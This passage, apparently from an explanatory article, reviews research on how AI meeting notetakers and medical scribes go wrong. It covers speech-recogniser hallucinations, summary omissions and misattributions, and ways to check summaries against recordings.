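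Real organisations would probably gain less, since the synthetic emails and slides contained no typing errors. Porada and colleagues also tried the Google system on eight real meetings. Giving it earlier notes and the meeting's title raised its faithfulness score from 3.50 to 3.63 out of 5, but eight meetings are too few to show much.

Records of past meetings can also introduce errors. Last year's minutes may record a decision to open the café on Mondays that the staff later dropped. A search for "café" and "Mondays" would find it, and the model could report it as today's decision. Porada and colleagues did not measure this directly, but in a smaller test, the Google system's faithfulness score fell slightly when it had all the files. They attribute this to the automatic judge penalising useful detail, but material imported from other meetings would also lower the score. It seems safer to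 use old records for spelling names and recognising voices, and to accept decisions only from the current recording.

### Sentences that nobody spoke

Modern speech recognisers can invent text because part of each one is a language model, which predicts the next token from the sound and the words so far. When the sound is faint or absent, it relies mostly on which words usually follow one another, and can produce a fluent sentence that nobody said.

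*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) was the first large outside study of the problem in Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. It used 13,140 short clips of interviews with people who had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. The team ran the clips through Whisper in April and May 2023, then hand-checked passages that differed between the runs and made the transcript longer than the real speech.

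Whisper hallucinated text for 187 clips, or 1.4%. Of these faulty transcripts, 38% contained something harmful, such as violence, made-up names or false medical details. One speaker was describing a boy with an umbrella, and Whisper added a passage about a killing with a "terror knife". The rate was higher for people with aphasia (1.7%) than for the control group (1.2%), and long stretches without speech made hallucinations more likely. The method misses any hallucination that was the same in both runs, so the true rate was probably higher.

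By December 2023, Whisper still invented text for only 12 of the 187 clips. Koenecke and colleagues found no inventions when they ran the same clips through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But the comparison favored the other services, because the researchers had picked the clips on which Whisper failed and would not have seen text that the other services invented on different clips.

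Later work suggests the problem is wider. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three newer recognisers from other developers wrote text for 25% to 29% of files that contained only noise. The paper's own system, which learns to recognise uncertain sound, did so for 4.5%.

Whisper also remains in heavy use. One version is downloaded about 4.6 million times a month, according to Zolkepli's *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026). That version wrote words for 61.9% of 42 clips of empty-room noise and 97% of 600 music clips. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier figure of 40.3% for the same version on other recordings without speech. These rates are for audio without speech, and most of a meeting is speech, so they don't measure how much of a meeting Whisper invents.

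Zolkepli's search of real recordings is closer to ordinary use. He looked for words transcribed where a speech detector found no voice, and for tokens repeated at least six times in a row. He found these faults in 2.94% of clips from meetings recorded with distant microphones, but in only 0.39% of clips from conference calls. Some of the gap could arise because the detector missed quiet voices, which would make correct words count as invented. Still, placing a microphone near each speaker is a cheap precaution.

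Training a speech recogniser to output no text when nobody is speaking can make it delete real speech. One version of Whisper trained on recordings without speech produced text for 16.7% of the empty-room clips, but it recovered 41.1% of short spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for the standard model. Zolkepli added training clips in which someone really says the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching". His best model produced text for 2.4% of the empty-room clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. It still produced text for 47.8% of real recordings without a voice, such as music and background sounds.

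### What summaries get wrong

Even a perfect transcript can produce a bad summary. *What's under the hood* (2024), a study of how to score meeting summaries, separates several types of error, and the café summary manages four of them:

- Omission: it leaves out Reyes's offer to ask about the cost.
- Misattribution: it gives the task to Lind.
- Incorrect reasoning: it treats a suggestion as a decision.
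- Hallucination, in a narrow sense that covers wrong dates, names and events: it invents an opening date.

All of these errors except the omission are faithfulness errors, and count as hallucinations in the wider sense. An omission doesn't add a false sentence, but a summary that reported Lind's idea without "Let's come back to it" would still mislead readers.

In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) looked for such errors in answers to questions about meetings. Their system generates natural questions about a transcript, learns which kinds models often answer badly, and generates more of those. A grading model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness and completeness, and a 3 or lower on either counted as a failure. Across 20 transcripts, GPT-5.2-chat failed on 5.2% of questions, GPT-4.1 on 10.1% and GPT-4.1-mini on 15.3%.

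Ordinary users would probably see fewer failures. On five of the transcripts, the adaptive search found failures in 7.1% of answers, compared with 2.9% when question types were chosen at random. But the assistants received finished transcripts, so the test leaves out errors from speech recognition.

Overconfident paraphrase, as with Lind's "maybe", accounted for 27.3% of the failures, unjustified figures for 16.9%, and statements attributed to the wrong speaker for 16.0%. Weaker models confused speakers more often, while GPT-5.2-chat stood out for inventing tasks. The errors of better models may therefore be fewer but no less serious. Failures were about twice as common in informal design meetings as in parliamentary sessions, where people speak in turn.

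### What doctors found in AI-written notes

The most careful human checks come from medicine, where AI "scribes" write visit notes from the conversation. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), 50 doctors compared 450 notes with the transcripts of mock consultations. Two doctors reviewed each sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

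| | Inventions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 | 1,712 |
| Rate | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Major | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Major, per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Invented facts were more likely than omissions to be dangerous, but omissions were so much more common that they made up most of the major errors. The difference in frequency may be smaller than it looks, because one missing fact can span several transcript sentences and be counted more than once. Major inventions appeared most often in the note's plan, the section most like a task list.

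The study comes from a company that develops such software, and it pools results from 18 versions of the system, including some poor ones. The doctors also worked from transcripts, so they could not catch speech recognition errors.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial scribes on 142 recorded or scripted consultations. In the 565 notes, one AI model flagged possible errors, and a panel of AI models tried to refute each one. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. Two clinicians checked separate samples of the surviving errors and upheld 32 of 33.

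Omissions made up only 23% of these findings, compared with 54% to 86% of errors in three earlier audits. The strict panel explains much of the difference. It upheld 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions, because a reviewer can usually argue that a missing fact was not needed. When Fox and colleagues gave a reviewing model a more lenient instruction, the share of notes found to have an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5% in a sample of 115. Omission is therefore still probably the most common fault, but error rates are hard to interpret without knowing what standard the reviewers used.

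Several medical scribes made the same kind of mistake as in the café example. They recorded a heart test as done when staff had yet to arrange it, and a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions. Under the researchers' grading scheme, 44 of the 46 findings of this kind were critical. In another consultation, a clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, but two of the products recorded the splint as fitted.

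Notes written by people are not necessarily better. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports a small outpatient trial in which raters compared 18 pairs of AI and human notes from the same appointments. The AI notes scored slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83 out of 5) and clearly higher for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94).

Misattribution is probably a larger problem in meetings than in consultations, because meetings have more speakers. Nobody seems to have graded the harm of each error type in ordinary meetings. Reporting a false decision or naming the wrong owner for a task is likely to do the most damage per error, because people and software act on that information.

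### Checking a summary against the recording

Some notetakers link each sentence of a summary to a moment in the recording. A link from the café "decision" would play Lind's suggestion, and a listener would hear "maybe" within seconds. Checking five decisions at 30 seconds each takes two and a half minutes, far less than replaying an hour. However, the clip has to run to the end of the discussion, or the listener may hear the mention of the thumb splint and miss the correction. Links also don't help listeners find omissions, because a point missing from the summary has no sentence to link.

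A stricter rule would require the software to quote the exact words in which someone made each decision it lists. Code can check that the words appear in the transcript. For the café, the best available quotation is "Maybe we could try", which most readers would see isn't a decision. But a sentence that the speech recogniser invented would also pass this check, so the quotation needs a link to the audio. No published test appears to have measured how many errors links or compulsory quotations help people catch.

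Evidence is mixed on whether listing the facts before writing the summary helps. Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues (2025) report in *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* that it improved scores for hallucination and omission by 2 points out of 5. Asgari and colleagues found the opposite with medical notes. In sets of 25 notes, an ordinary structured prompt produced 4 major inventions and 24 major omissions, while listing the facts first produced 25 and 47. Doctors checked the medical notes, whereas an automatic evaluator scored the meeting summaries, which favours the medical result. But the two systems also differed in many other ways, so a developer would have to test the extra step before trusting it.

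Automatic checkers are worst at detecting missing content. Fox and colleagues summarise a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), in which AI judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 at recognising notes with added or altered content, but 0.50 to 0.63 at recognising notes with missing content. Guessing scores 0.5. When the judge listed the facts in the transcript and looked for each one in the note, it caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete ones.

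Participants can help correct a meeting record because they know what they meant, but a summary they read afterwards may mislead them. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) describes a system that lets them correct speaker labels during the meeting, while their memory is fresh. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes an experiment by Sim, Eiger and Kohno with short animated clips of a car hitting a pedestrian. Nineteen of 20 summaries by two AI systems left out the collision. People who read a summary with a wrong detail tended to remember the event as the summary described it.

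The experiment used video clips, not meetings, but it suggests that before reading the summary, Reyes should say what he agreed to do or listen to the meeting clip. Asking each person only about their own tasks also helps, since people tend to skim a long document that looks right. Fox and colleagues did not measure which errors doctors catch before signing a note, but they report a warning from a British regulator's workshop that clinicians check less as a product proves reliable.

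These checks all work best with the original recording. If the museum keeps only the transcript, nobody can later show that Whisper invented a sentence in it. But a recording also preserves gossip, personnel matters and trade secrets. Bussewitz (2026) reports in *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* that some companies resell notetaker data or train models on it, and that privacy advocates fear the companies create voiceprints without consent. Lawyers also worry about confidentiality. In February 2026, a New York judge ordered a defendant to give prosecutors documents he had prepared for his lawyers, because he had already shared them with Claude.

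One compromise is to keep the full recording for a few weeks, until everyone has confirmed their tasks, and then delete everything except the clips that support the decisions. This removes most of the private conversation, but also the evidence of anything the summary left out, so participants need to check for missing items first.
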